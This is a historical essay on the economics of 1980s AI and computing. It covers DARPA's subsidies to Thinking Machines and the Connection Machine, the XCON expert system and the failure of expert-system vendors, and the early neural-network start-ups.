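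In early 1984 DARPA agreed to pay $3 million for a machine with 16,000 processors, with an option to pay another $1.65 million for one with 64,000. This is evidently the contract that Taubes valued at $4.5 million. DARPA asked for better connections between distant processors so that the machine could handle more kinds of problems. It also ruled out floating-point hardware.

Floating-point arithmetic stores a number as a few digits and a power, as in 2.4 × 10³, and scientists rely on it because their numbers can be very large or very small. DARPA reasoned that including it would add cost and that AI programs, which mostly manipulate symbols, could do without it. Roland and Shiman write that DARPA also didn't want established supercomputer makers such as Cray Research to think it was funding a competitor, though the agency did not say this openly.

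Taubes described the design process mainly as a dispute inside the company. In his version, Hillis and Handler wanted a pure AI machine, while Howard Resnikoff, the research director, wanted one that could solve a wider range of problems. They argued for a year and Resnikoff lost. *Final Report*, a study by MIT students who interviewed former staff, instead describes Resnikoff as a firm supporter of staying with AI after the first machine had disappointed people. The two accounts may refer to different times. In any case, Resnikoff could hardly have obtained floating-point hardware in 1984, because the company's main funder had forbidden it.

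### Few buyers for the first machine

The company's first model, the CM-1, had 65,536 processors, sixteen on each of 4,096 chips. The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* describes the wiring as a 12-dimensional hypercube. Each chip had a twelve-digit binary address and a direct link to each of the twelve chips whose addresses differed from its own by one digit. Following a link changed one digit, so a message could reach any chip in at most twelve steps.

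Each processor handled one bit at a time, so adding two 32-bit numbers took at least 32 steps. The machine was fast only because so many processors worked at once. Each processor had just 4,096 bits of memory, enough for about 500 letters of text. The whole machine held 32 megabytes, but all but the shortest documents were too long to fit in one processor's memory. Gerard Salton, an expert on text searching at Cornell, got "horrible" results when he tried to search documents with it, according to *Final Report*. Data could enter and leave only through the Lisp machine, which was slow.

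The CM-1 went very well as a DARPA project. The company finished the 16,000-processor version in May 1985, six weeks early, and the full machine by the end of that year. But it was hard to sell. Its only high-level language was a version of Lisp, while scientists wrote in Fortran and had years of work in those programs. It also lacked floating-point arithmetic, and the computer designer Gordon Bell called it "a dog" for general scientific work. AI researchers were the most likely to want one, but few of their laboratories had $5 million to spend.

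Taubes counted seven sales by Thinking Machines and wrote that DARPA subsidised most of them. Roland and Shiman count twelve by the summer of 1987, with DARPA buying about half. University laboratories also got large discounts, so the company earned less than the list price suggests. Resnikoff told Taubes that the company had lost three years by designing for an AI "nonmarket".

### From AI to scientific computing

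The company announced the CM-2 in April 1987. It ran Fortran and had 2,048 floating-point chips, one for every 32 of the original processors. David Waltz, who led the company's AI group, said that many early customers did most of their computing on these chips and ignored the 64,000 one-bit processors, which had been the point of the design. For a later model, the CM-200, the engineers rewrote the system software to "get the bit processors out of the way", as *Final Report* puts it, and programs ran three to five times faster.

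Thinking Machines also changed how it described itself. In brochures from about 1986, it presented itself as a firm devoted to parallel processing and artificial intelligence. By 1989 it described itself as serving "business and science" and did not mention AI. *Technology* (Los Angeles Times, 1991) reported that the CM-200 cost roughly $10 million and that its uses included weather prediction, oil exploration and car design.

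DARPA does not explain all of Thinking Machines' shift toward scientific computing. The company held a workshop on scientific computing and floating-point arithmetic in the spring of 1986, when DARPA was still committed to machine intelligence. Physicists had asked for the floating-point chips, and the company's own managers wanted a bigger market. The customers' interest came first, and DARPA helped to pay for the CM-2 after Squires saw that it could be useful for numerical work.

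DARPA itself turned away from AI more than a year after the workshop. In November 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over its computing office. He compared DARPA to a surfer waiting for a good wave, and thought his predecessors had behaved like swimmers struggling towards a distant point regardless of the current. He believed that AI was possible in principle but lacked the necessary ideas, and that spending more on the existing methods would not achieve it.

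Schwartz visited the laboratories and asked what they had achieved. At Carnegie Mellon University, researchers gave him half an hour of figures on their progress in speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, and he replied that he saw no new ideas. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz ended the self-driving vehicle project and reduced spending on expert systems. But speech recognition got more money, partly because its researchers were creating standard tests that could measure progress, and Schwartz began new programmes in neural networks and machine learning.

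Parallel computing was the opportunity Schwartz had been waiting for. Squires now wanted a computer that could do a trillion floating-point operations a second (a teraflop). He had already worked with officials from other agencies on a national plan for faster computers and networks, which the White House science office published in 1987. The plan proposed $1.74 billion of new spending over five years. It became the high-performance computing programme, which gradually absorbed Strategic Computing. DARPA published no annual reports on Strategic Computing after 1988 and dropped it from the budget in 1993.

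The new programme's stated aim was to solve "grand challenges" such as modelling the climate and working out how proteins fold. Roland and Shiman criticise this harshly, arguing that the machines came first and officials then collected problems to suit them. They describe Squires's plan as the old programme with the AI taken out.

The new goal brought Thinking Machines an initial contract of $12 million, and the company promised to deliver a scaled-down teraflop machine by 1992. Roland and Shiman raise the possibility that Hillis, perhaps under pressure from Squires, pursued raw speed at the expense of what customers could use. The teraflop goal looks more like the sponsor's choice than the CM-2's floating-point chips did, because industry analysts in 1992 expected most growth in supercomputing to come from business.

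Thinking Machines had an opening in the commercial market. American Express had bought two Connection Machines, and large firms were starting to search their customer records for patterns, which could take an ordinary mainframe days. Waltz and a colleague, Craig Stanfill, had argued for this market in the 1980s. According to Taubes, management kept discussing a business group without starting one. Hillis later complained that the money was in "handling Wal-Mart's inventory rather than searching for the origins of the universe". Companies also disliked the machines' frequent breakdowns, which university researchers had tolerated.

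### How much the subsidies mattered

Thinking Machines made its first profit in 1989, $700,000 on revenue of $45 million. A single CM-1 had sold for about $5 million, about seven times that profit. At that price, losing one sale would have given the company a loss for the year if its margin on the machine was above 14 percent.

In August 1991 the Wall Street Journal revealed that DARPA had subsidised the sale of about 24 Connection Machines in recent years, sometimes paying the full price. Taubes put the total at $55 million, or 20 percent of Thinking Machines' revenue up to then. That averages $2.3 million per machine. If DARPA made the payments over the five years after the CM-1 went on sale, they averaged $11 million a year, when the company's best annual profit was $1 million.

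The true share may have been higher than 20 percent. If $55 million was a fifth of all revenue, the company must have taken in $275 million by August 1991. Its revenue was $45 million in 1989 and $65 million in 1990, so it would have needed another $165 million from other years. That seems a lot for a company that had sold no more than about a dozen machines by the middle of 1987.

Under the survival condition, these purchases would count as sales (S), but they behaved like outside money (F) because one agency could end them all at once. A manager who looked only at total sales would have thought the company much safer than it was.

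### Two views of DARPA's role

The Journal's story angered other makers of parallel computers. According to Tech Monitor, they complained that DARPA favoured Intel, Thinking Machines and Tera, which was a long way from shipping its first computer, over firms such as nCube, MasPar and Bolt, Beranek & Newman. A laboratory that chose a favoured supplier could get its machine cheaply, or even free, and with less paperwork. Henry Burkhardt, founder of the rival firm Kendall Square Research, told Taubes that "Vendors handed money by the government have no interest in solving customers' problems".

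Burkhardt had an obvious grievance, but people inside Thinking Machines said similar things. Lew Tucker, one of its research directors, recalled that nobody had asked them to work out how a machine would make money: "Our charter was to build an interesting machine." The company's slowness over business customers also supports Burkhardt. But "no interest" is an overstatement, because Thinking Machines sent engineers to work at customers' sites and report back, and some returned convinced that the CM-1 had fundamental flaws. While DARPA was still subsidising sales, the company added Fortran and floating-point chips because users demanded them. The subsidies seem to have made it slow to respond to customers and selective about them, since it listened to physicists more readily than to retailers.

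Eric Gilliam, who writes histories of research organisations, judges DARPA by what it added to the technology base, and by that standard he considers the Connection Machine the best project in Squires's programme. DARPA wanted to know whether tens of thousands of processors could work together on one problem, and it got a working machine ahead of schedule. Later models added what the first one lacked, as planned under gray coding. According to History of Information, the CM-2 won the Gordon Bell Prize for fast parallel computing in 1989, and its successor, the CM-5, won it in 1993.

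Gilliam thinks Thinking Machines' real mistake was to take money from both DARPA, which wanted better technology, and investors, who wanted a profitable business. A frugal organisation could have run on DARPA's money alone and raised private capital once it had something to sell. Or it could have found several sponsors, as Bolt, Beranek & Newman had done in the 1960s and 1970s.

This is a fair way to judge a research agency, although it uses Kahn's goal for the programme rather than the one Cooper presented to Congress. It also leaves out the effect on rival companies. If DARPA's subsidies drew customers away from other designs, the technology base lost whatever those companies would have learned, and nobody can say how much that was. Bolt, Beranek & Newman left the parallel computer business at about the time of the Journal's story, but it had received DARPA money too, and its most ambitious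 machine had already run far over budget.

DARPA's choice was not the only route to parallel computing. A British company was already selling a machine with 4,096 processors when Hillis made his proposal. Hillis proposed using many more, and DARPA paid to find out whether that would work.

### Bankruptcy

The Bush administration, embarrassed by the story, ended DARPA's special treatment of Thinking Machines. The company lost $17 million in 1992 and $20 million in 1993, and filed for bankruptcy protection on 17 August 1994. Accounts of its failure are more complicated than the loss of a sponsor.

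Roland and Shiman report that revenue peaked at $92 million in 1992, the year after the scandal. Total spending, estimated roughly as revenue minus profit, rose by 70 percent, from about $64 million in 1990 to about $109 million in 1992, while revenue grew by about 40 percent. These figures show that costs were a large part of the problem. They don't show that the company could do without DARPA, because some of the 1992 revenue probably came from orders placed earlier or from other government programmes.

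Many of those costs came from decisions made in the good years. After the small profit of 1989, Handler signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year, more than eight times that profit. The rent was $37 a square foot, while the software company Lotus paid $8 across the street. She hired another 120 people, bringing the staff to more than 400. She also turned down mergers and a stock market listing when several large computer companies were interested, because she expected the teraflop machine to succeed without them.

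That machine, the CM-5, used standard processors of the kind found in workstations. The company took 18 months to agree on the change. When it announced the CM-5 in October 1991, the latest chips weren't ready, and the first machines were slower than the CM-2. Competitors were already selling faster machines. In 1993 a new president turned the company towards business customers and looked for a partner. Sun Microsystems and IBM were interested but didn't want its debts, which included $36 million in future rent.

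*Cash-Starved Cray Computer Closes, Seeks Chapter 11* (Smith, 1995) reported the bankruptcy of another famous supercomputer company, but also noted that supercomputer sales were growing fast. Scientists and engineers were expected to spend about $1.5 billion that year on machines costing less than $2 million each. Most of these machines used a few dozen workstation processors or fewer. The falling price of ordinary computers, which had ruined the Lisp machine, was now hurting the makers of supercomputers. Thinking Machines would have faced this pressure even if DARPA had kept buying its machines.

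DARPA also supported Intel's parallel computers, and the same newspaper story exposed both companies. But Smith noted that Intel's supercomputer division could draw on money from its parent company's other businesses, while Thinking Machines had no other business to support it.

### What parallel computing kept

Thinking Machines itself had abandoned the one-bit processor by the CM-5, but the way of programming it lasted longer. Most earlier approaches to parallel computing required the programmer to split a job into separate tasks for different processors. On the Connection Machine, the programmer wrote one sequence of instructions, and the machine applied each instruction to every item in a large set of data. Guy Steele and others at the company worked out and named the basic operations of this "data-parallel" style.

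One of the most useful operations was the parallel prefix, which can turn a list of numbers into running totals. An ordinary computer goes down the list and adds one number at a time. If each number has its own processor, every processor can add the value one place to its left, then the value two places to its left, then four, and so on. The list 3, 1, 4, 2 becomes 3, 4, 5, 6 after one step and 3, 4, 8, 10 after two, which are the correct totals. Because the distance doubles each time, a list of a million numbers takes only 20 steps.

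The company also worked with the committee revising Fortran. It built the draft standard's new array operations into its own version, so a scientist could write one line that acted on a whole table of numbers, and the software would divide the work among the processors.

DARPA required the companies and universities in the programme to let one another use whatever they developed with its money, so a funded project could still use ideas from one that had lost its funding. When DARPA cancelled Non-Von, a parallel computer at Columbia University, Thinking Machines took over the idea of reading from many disks at once and built it into the CM-2's storage system.

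Roland and Shiman regard the bankruptcy as the end of both the company and its original goal of building a thinking machine, though Hillis and DARPA had largely given up on that goal several years earlier. Afterward, a small software firm carried on under the same name, selling programs for its former competitors' computers. Its first new product searched business databases for patterns.

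## Expert systems: who gained and who paid to maintain them

Thinking Machines sold mainly to laboratories, which didn't have to earn money with its computers. Expert-system companies sold to businesses as well, and some of those businesses profited greatly. The most famous expert system, XCON, reportedly saved its owner, DEC, tens of millions of dollars a year. Yet by 1988 all four leading American expert-system companies had lost money and cut staff. Customers kept most of the gains, partly because they owned the knowledge in the rules and had to keep it up to date.

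### How XCON worked

DEC let customers choose the parts of a computer individually, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. A typical machine in its new VAX line had about 90 parts. Orders often left out something essential or combined parts that wouldn't work together. Employees called technical editors checked every order and wrote instructions for assembling the machine, and this work delayed production. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate the job with ordinary programs.

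In December 1978 DEC discussed the problem with John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who warned of an AI winter). McDermott recalled in *The Formative Years* that the manager in charge wanted to believe in the idea but would not pay for it until he saw a prototype. McDermott built one in OPS, a rule language that came out of DARPA-funded research.

OPS works forward from the facts of the current case, which it keeps in a "working memory". On each cycle it finds the rules whose conditions are all true, picks one and carries out its action. This changes the facts, so different rules may apply on the next cycle. A toy version with three rules could check orders for disk drives:

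1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in that slot.
3. If a controller has no place yet and no cabinet has a free slot, add an empty cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet that other parts will fill. Only rule 1 applies at first, so the program adds a controller. The first cabinet has no room for it, so rule 3 adds a second cabinet. Rule 2 then puts the controller in the second cabinet. No rule applies any more, so the program stops.

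Nobody programmed the rules to run in the order 1, 3, 2. That made it easy to add knowledge, because the programmer could write a new rule without deciding when it should run. But it also made the effects of an outdated rule hard to foresee. If DEC released a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 would add an unnecessary second controller, and rule 3 might then add a cabinet to hold it.

Real rules were longer. One that McDermott translated into English had eight conditions, and its only action was to start checking whether there was panel space for one type of part. When two rules applied and one was more specific, OPS used that one, so exceptions took precedence over general rules.

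The prototype took three person-months and had about 250 rules, enough for simple orders. McDermott then corrected it with the help of DEC's experts. A mistake usually led them to several related special cases, and by September 1979 the program had 750 rules, with twice as many for special cases as for the basic task. That autumn six experts checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to correct. DEC began to use it regularly in January 1980.

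The project also had some luck. McDermott and DEC almost started with the older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many parts. McDermott thought that if they had, DEC would probably never have adopted the program.

### Savings and upkeep

Estimates of XCON's value differ. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives the same figure and adds that the program had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 percent accuracy. The University of Auckland says that DEC claimed savings of about $40 million a year and that the system cost "many millions". Any such estimate requires guessing how many mistakes people would have made without the program. DEC also sold computers for AI work, so it benefited from the publicity.

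The lower figure is at least plausible. XCON handled an average of about 12,000 orders a year up to 1986, so savings of $25 million a year would come to roughly $2,000 an order, which is small compared with the price of most of the machines.

These savings depended on constant upkeep. Polit, who worked at DEC, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC first gave XCON to engineers who mostly knew little about AI and had never used its programming language. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it themselves. When DEC acquired a related program that helped its sales staff put orders together, the XCON group had no time to maintain it as well. DEC then set up a training programme for maintainers, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

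XCON kept growing because DEC kept introducing new products. It had 2,500 rules when Polit described it. A few years later, in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) counted 6,200 rules and reported that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 changes a year, or 60 a week, even if no rule changed more than once. XCON still worked satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, so DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting the program in it.

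If each of these changes took one person a day, including testing, the work would occupy about 14 people all year. At $100,000 each, they would cost DEC $1.4 million. With savings of $2,000 an order, the first 700 orders of the year would cover this. But a company with equally complicated products and only 500 orders a year would lose money on the same program, even if it worked just as well.

Upkeep costs thus favoured organisations that made the same kind of decision thousands of times. A small user had to make as many updates as a large one, because the number depended on how fast the products, prices or regulations changed. Many projects never got far enough to need upkeep. In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987) described their system as one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation.

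The difficulty of maintaining rules also led to new research. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains that the designers of earlier methods gave little thought to maintenance because they expected a thorough analysis at the start to produce a complete set of rules. With ripple-down rules, an expert who sees a wrong answer attaches an exception to the rule that produced it. The exception applies only where that rule would have applied, so it can't disrupt the rest of the program.

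### Large gains for users

American Express staff had to judge, many times a day, whether to approve unusual card purchases, a kind of decision that suited an expert system. In 1986 American Express hired a company called Inference to build the Authorizer's Assistant, which advised them. Phillips reports that the first prototype had 520 rules and took six months. The gain in productivity alone gave American Express an internal rate of return of 45 to 67 percent, meaning the investment earned as much as money lent at that annual interest rate.

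Other financial companies also reported large benefits. Johnson, Hewett and colleagues (1988), in *Expert systems*, drew on research by Ovum, a London firm that sold market reports. Security Pacific, a Californian bank, said its fraud-detection system had prevented potential losses of $144,000 in one weekend. Banque Hervet in France cut the time to decide on a small business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. These were the users' own accounts, and Johnson and colleagues noted that users rarely gave explicit financial returns.

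Inference did much worse than its customer. According to Phillips, Inference raised about $30 million in venture capital over at least eight rounds, and its consulting unit was its only profitable part from 1988 to 1990.

How expert-system companies charged explains part of this difference. They sold copies of a program and hours of labour, so they earned the same whether a customer used the program for a thousand decisions or a million. But American Express saved more with every purchase its staff checked.

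The oil-services company Schlumberger avoided this problem. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Reid Smith of Schlumberger said that the company had been selling AI-based products since 1983 for "50 cents a foot". Unlike a software start-up, Schlumberger already had a business interpreting measurements from oil wells, so it could use expert systems in that service and charge for each use.

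### Shells, consulting and finished applications

Expert-system companies could sell shells, build custom systems for individual clients, or write finished applications for one industry.

Shells looked the most profitable. A company wrote the inference engine and the editing tools once, and each further copy cost almost nothing to make. IntelliCorp, founded by Stanford researchers, charged $60,000 for its shell, the Knowledge Engineering Environment (KEE). Investors liked shells because revenue could grow much faster than the number of employees.

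Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, argues that expert-system shells failed as a business because they left customers to acquire and represent the knowledge, which was the main cost of an expert system. Few customers could do it. IntelliCorp ran "apprenticeship programs" to teach them, but its own engineers built or helped closely with most of the successful systems that used KEE, its shell. Carl Wolf, who ran Gold Hill, a company that sold Lisp for personal computers, said AI products were selling to "people who are very, very smart", of whom there were few.

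Shell makers also earned little from the upkeep that cost users so much. Peter Hart, who co-founded two AI companies, told the museum's meeting that business software of the time typically carried a maintenance fee of about 15 percent a year. On a $60,000 shell, that would be $9,000. The fee paid for repairs and improvements to the shell, while the customer's own staff or hired consultants revised the rules. For a customer with a large rule base like XCON's, the fee would be a tiny part of maintenance spending.

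Custom consulting gave the companies a share of that spending, but revenue could grow only as fast as they hired people. The work also tied them to a few large clients. Carnegie Group, which Carnegie Mellon scientists founded in 1983, earned 90 percent of its revenue from custom software in 1986. Several clients had also bought shares in it. Carnegie Group had trouble settling on one product because DEC and Texas Instruments wanted products they could sell, while Ford and the telephone company US West wanted programs they could use.

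Applied Expert Systems (Apex) sold PlanPower, a program for financial planners that came with the rules already inside, which should have solved the problem of the empty shell. Johnson and colleagues reported that an Apex system at the insurer John Hancock doubled the business from sales calls. But Apex depended heavily on another insurer, Travelers, which used PlanPower to advise on tax shelters. When Congress changed the tax laws, Travelers gave up that business, and Apex's annual revenue fell from $8 or $9 million to $2 million "in a day", as Phillips puts it.

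Palladian, which put the expertise of MIT business professors into software for managers, did no better. It raised more than $20 million, but its annual revenue probably never passed $3 million. In 1987 it charged $136,000 for a copy of its Operations Advisor, a program for planning production. Later that year it sold the whole product to Carnegie Group for $30,000. Both Apex and Palladian had written their programs for Lisp machines, which few of their customers wanted to buy.

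### The four leading companies

The trade press called Carnegie Group, IntelliCorp, Teknowledge and Inference the "Gang of Four". Phillips recorded how much money each had raised by 1986. The "worst year" in the table is a judgement, because not all of the companies' annual losses are on record.

| Company | Funding by 1986 | Main product | Main payer | Worst year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
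| Carnegie Group | $11 million | Knowledge Craft | Large corporate clients, some of them shareholders | 1992: lost its defence business, 40% of revenue | Logica bought it for $35 million in 1998 |
| IntelliCorp | $29 million | KEE | Stock-market investors and buyers of KEE | 1991: a $34 million sale of the company fell through | Moved into other business software |
| Teknowledge | $17 million | S.1 and M.1 | Corporate shareholders and consulting clients | 1988: lost $10 million on revenue of $14 million | Merged with American Cimflex; closed between 2007 and 2010 |
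| Inference | $15 million | Automated Reasoning Tool (ART) | Ford, Lockheed and venture capitalists | 1988–90: only consulting made a profit | Split in 1995; eGain bought the help-desk half in 1999 or 2000 |

Teknowledge, which Stanford researchers founded in 1981, fell fastest. Companies including General Motors and Procter & Gamble bought shares. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Software Gang Puts 'Experts' in the Office*, it made a profit of $710,000 on revenue of $14.6 million in the year to June 1986, and investors valued it at about 100 times its earnings. But four customers had provided 47 percent of its revenue the year before. The year after that profit, Tech Monitor reported, it expected to lose about $2.9 million, even with sales up 40 percent to about $20.5 million.

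Teknowledge's sales then fell to $3.8 million in one quarter, probably the last of 1987, down 31 percent from a year earlier. The company lost $6.7 million that quarter, including the cost of reorganising, according to Tech Monitor. It cut 60 of its 200 jobs, closed its direct sales operation and turned to services. It still had $34 million in working capital, enough to cover about five more quarterly losses of that size.

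Falling prices contributed to Teknowledge's troubles. Its M.1, a shell for personal computers, first sold for $12,000 but cost $1,500 by 1986. Another company then brought out a shell for $99. Competition from cheap products forced Teknowledge to cut the planned price of its next shell, Copernicus, to 35 percent of the original figure. Customers who outgrew M.1 would have had to rewrite their rules to use S.1, the company's more powerful shell, because the two were incompatible.

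Carnegie Group was the most exposed to individual clients. It did not make a profit until after 1989. In 1992 it lost the defence work that had brought in 40 percent of its revenue and laid off a fifth of its staff. It recovered and went public in 1995, but the next year a telecommunications client cancelled a contract worth 30 percent of revenue. Layoffs can quickly reduce a consulting company's costs, but they also reduce the staff time it has to sell.

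IntelliCorp had largely avoided investment from big companies. Its president, Gene Kromer, told the Los Angeles Times that with General Motors as a shareholder, "you may not conduct much business with Ford, Chrysler and Toyota". This spared IntelliCorp the conflicts Carnegie Group had, but didn't give it a growing market. In 1989, its last profitable year, the company earned nearly $1 million on revenue of $22 million. It then promoted a different programming tool over KEE, and confused customers stopped buying.

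### The forecast and the slump

In 1986 the consulting firm DM Data forecast that expert-system software revenue would rise from $74 million in 1985 to $810 million in 1990, an average of 61 percent a year. The Los Angeles Times called the later figures speculative and noted that the market already seemed to be cooling.

The closest figure for actual revenue is Phillips's estimate of about $400 million, which covers AI as a whole. Even if all of it had come from expert systems, it would have been just under half the forecast. IntelliCorp's sales, a narrower but more direct comparison, rose by about 18 percent between its 1986 and 1989 financial years, while DM Data had expected the industry's revenue to quadruple over roughly the same period.

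Johnson and colleagues described 1987 and 1988 as a "terrible period" for the business. They reported losses and staff cuts at all four companies, and losses at most of the British pioneers. Users had rejected the idea of paying $50,000 a copy for a single-user tool, and tools sold for around $100 had not made expert systems a mass-market product like the spreadsheet.

Use of expert systems was increasing during this slump. Ovum contacted 29 leading banks in the United States and Europe in the spring of 1988 and found working expert systems at 19 of them. It studied 12 in detail, and at least seven had gone into operation within the previous year. These banks were at the forefront of the field, so they are weak evidence about the average company. But the findings suggest that many users needed several years to get results, while investors had valued the sellers as if results would come at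 once.

Ovum concluded that a second wave had begun and that the business would grow by more than 30 percent a year well into the 1990s. It correctly predicted that users would choose ordinary computers and more modest projects, but its growth forecast was much too optimistic for the leading companies. Peter Friedland, a founder of IntelliCorp, recalled that the company's sales grew slowly until a downturn around 1992, after which it became mainly a service business.

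### Brittle programs or bad business?

One explanation is that the technology was too limited. Senator describes expert systems as brittle, meaning they gave unreliable answers at the edges of their knowledge. They had no common sense, could not learn and were expensive to maintain. They also often handled only a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed diseases perfectly would save a doctor little time, because diagnosis takes up little of the day. Amdahl's law limited the value of neural-network chips in much the same way.

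XCON and the Authorizer's Assistant succeeded despite these weaknesses. Both handled a narrow, frequent decision for an owner that could afford to maintain the rules. But brittleness limited the number of such customers, and because of it a seller could rarely reuse one client's rules for another without a lot of new work.

The founders themselves described bad business decisions. Hart told the museum's meeting that he and his colleagues had started Machine Intelligence in 1978 with a "breathtakingly naïve business plan" to create one company whose business was to create other companies. Gary Hendrix, another founder, said the company lasted about ten years, spent more than $20 million of investors' money and never made a profit. Edward Feigenbaum regretted that IntelliCorp had not invested in other businesses while it had plenty of cash from selling shares. Its founders were specialists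 in expert systems and biology, and they had not thought of buying something like a security company.

Hendrix's next company, Symantec, is the best evidence for this explanation. He started it to develop a program that answered database questions in ordinary English, using technology from Machine Intelligence. Symantec sold boxed software through distributors, without months of consulting, and later moved into computer security. It became far more successful than any of the Gang of Four. But it prospered by leaving AI, so although its history shows how a better strategy could save a company, it is weak evidence about whether one could have saved expert systems.

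Neuron Data is a better test, since it stayed with the technology. Its shell was written in C rather than Lisp, which clearly helped, and by the early 1990s it ran on machines from the Macintosh to mainframes. The company became the largest seller of AI tools, with more than 10,000 licensees, and survived the slump. But John Price, its former director of technical marketing, told Phillips that customers built impressive programs with the shell and never put them into everyday use. He thought that ordinary computer departments had to be able to maintain AI programs, and that the early companies never came close to making this possible.

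Inference's founders had doubted the market for shells from the start. One of them, Chuck Williams, said publicly in 1983 that a strategy based on development tools would not work. Inference still launched a shell, the Automated Reasoning Tool (ART), in 1984. Brad Allen, who helped to build it, told the museum's meeting that ART was bringing in about $1 million a month within a few months. Some of this came from the federal government, at a time when Strategic Computing was paying defence contractors to learn about AI. Phillips calls the resulting demand for tools an artificial market. Many buyers wanted to find out what expert systems could do, and did not need more copies once they knew.

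By about 1988, in Allen's account, customers were tired of paying for Lisp machines, connecting them to their mainframes and building large sets of rules. Using Lisp machines had been a business choice, which Inference corrected by moving to ordinary computers. Rules were still hard to build after the move, because that difficulty came from the technology.

The founders were speaking thirty years later, and people whose companies failed may prefer to blame their business plans rather than their ideas. Even so, the two explanations are compatible. Because rules didn't transfer well from one customer to another, sellers had to choose between empty shells, which few customers could use, and custom work, which grew slowly. Expensive hardware, high prices and reliance on a few clients made a difficult business worse. Better managers would probably have kept more of the companies alive, as Neuron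 Data's did, but they could not have earned sums as large as XCON's from customers without its volume of orders.

### What survived

Inference found its best market by making the knowledge easier to maintain. Around 1990 its researchers turned to case-based reasoning, which stores past problems with their solutions and looks for those most like a new problem. Adding a case doesn't change the others, so users no longer had to work out how a new rule might affect thousands of existing ones. The resulting product, CBR Express, helped support staff answer customers' calls. Allen said it sold quickly while sales of shells lagged, and that the company went on to earn $20 to $30 million a year. In 1995 Williams took ART into a separate company, Brightware, which later developed software for answering customers' emails.

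Rule-based programs also became a routine part of business software. Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, which put the rules next to the data they used. Neuron Data dropped the AI label and sold "business rules" software for websites and telephone systems. Newer companies, including Trilogy, sold configuration tools that did for other manufacturers what XCON had done for DEC. Phillips noted that these companies built knowledge of particular industries into their products, but that installing the products still took a lot of consulting.

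NASA preserved much of ART's design. Its Johnson Space Center was Inference's first customer and wanted to use ART in Mission Control, but ART ran on Lisp machines, which didn't fit NASA's tightly regulated systems. Allen recalled that NASA also didn't want to spend any more on ART. NASA's programmers therefore wrote their own version, CLIPS, which copied ART's rule language and the behaviour of its inference engine. They distributed it cheaply, and it was widely used by the late 1990s. Instead of suing, Inference turned NASA's code into a new product for personal computers and ordinary workstations.

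## Early neural-network companies and the search for a paying problem

Expert-system companies spent much of their effort turning specialists' knowledge into rules. In 1987 and 1988, while those companies were losing money, a new group of start-ups offered a way to skip that work. A neural network learns from past cases, so a bank with good records of its loans could train one without interviewing its loan officers. DEC had started with a task and looked for a technique, but most of these start-ups still had to find a task that someone would pay for.

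### The boom and DARPA's study

The United States had 35 to 40 neural-network start-ups by September 1988, according to *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. Tom Schwartz, a consultant, estimated that fewer than 12 copies of neural-network modelling software were in use in June 1987 and almost 10,000 in July 1988. He expected sales of such tools to grow by 50 percent a year and reach $150 million by 1992. Leon Cooper, a Nobel prize-winning physicist and founder of the start-up Nestor, thought the technology would matter as much as the telephone or the transistor. Gerald Michalski, a market analyst, was more cautious and said it was not yet an industry.

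A February 1989 article, reprinted in Popular Science's *From the archives*, lists what people hoped to build with neural networks, namely computer loan officers and bond traders for businesses, robot control for factories, and self-steering tanks for the armed forces. Almost all neural networks at the time were simulations on ordinary computers.

In 1987, to judge how much of this to believe, DARPA asked for position papers and received almost 300. It also paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to run a national study under Bernard Widrow of Stanford. Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) records that panel members heard some 250 presentations in five months. They kept returning to three questions from the physicist Richard Feynman: What good are neural networks? How do you know? What other techniques could do the same job, and how well?

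The panels reviewed 77 applications and examined 11 closely. Only four of the 11 were in use outside the laboratory:

- Nestor's program judged the risk of loan applications.
- GTE, a telephone and electrical company, used a network to watch over a production line for fluorescent bulbs.
- Intel sold a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of 100 words.
- Nearly all long-distance telephone systems used a device with a single artificial neuron to stabilise voice signals. The panels thought this was perhaps the greatest commercial success so far.

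Feynman's last question was the hardest to answer well. A network that recognised spoken vowels made as many errors as the best conventional program. Another could tell an underwater metal cylinder from a rock 90 percent of the time, which compared favourably with people and other methods, but its developers had tested it on only 104 signals. Results like these justified more research but gave customers little reason to replace something that already worked.

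The panels blamed the hardware for much of the shortage of useful products. They estimated that the computers then available could process about 10 million connections a second, while a fly's nervous system managed a billion. They warned that without better machines, the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness". But their own charts show the existing applications needed only a small part of the capacity researchers already had. The shortage had other causes too at the time, and the panels mentioned the lack of funding.

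Some participants stood to gain from a favourable report. Employees of Nestor and another start-up, HNC, sat on the panels, and Cooper was a technical consultant. The study recommended that DARPA spend $400 million over eight years, or $50 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that in November 1988 the Pentagon committed $33 million over 17 months, about $23 million a year, and would decide on further funding only after seeing the results. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* called it a "seed grant" programme. DARPA was not going to support a neural-network company as it had supported Thinking Machines, so most start-ups needed customers.

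### Synaptics leaves for touchpads

Synaptics had one of the most ambitious plans. Federico Faggin, who had earlier co-founded the chip maker Zilog, started the company with Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology. Mead designed analog chips that imitated the retina and the cochlea, part of the inner ear. Heppenheimer's *Neural Net Scientists Take Long View* quoted one of the company's investors, Jim Bochnowski, as admitting that "we might be too early".

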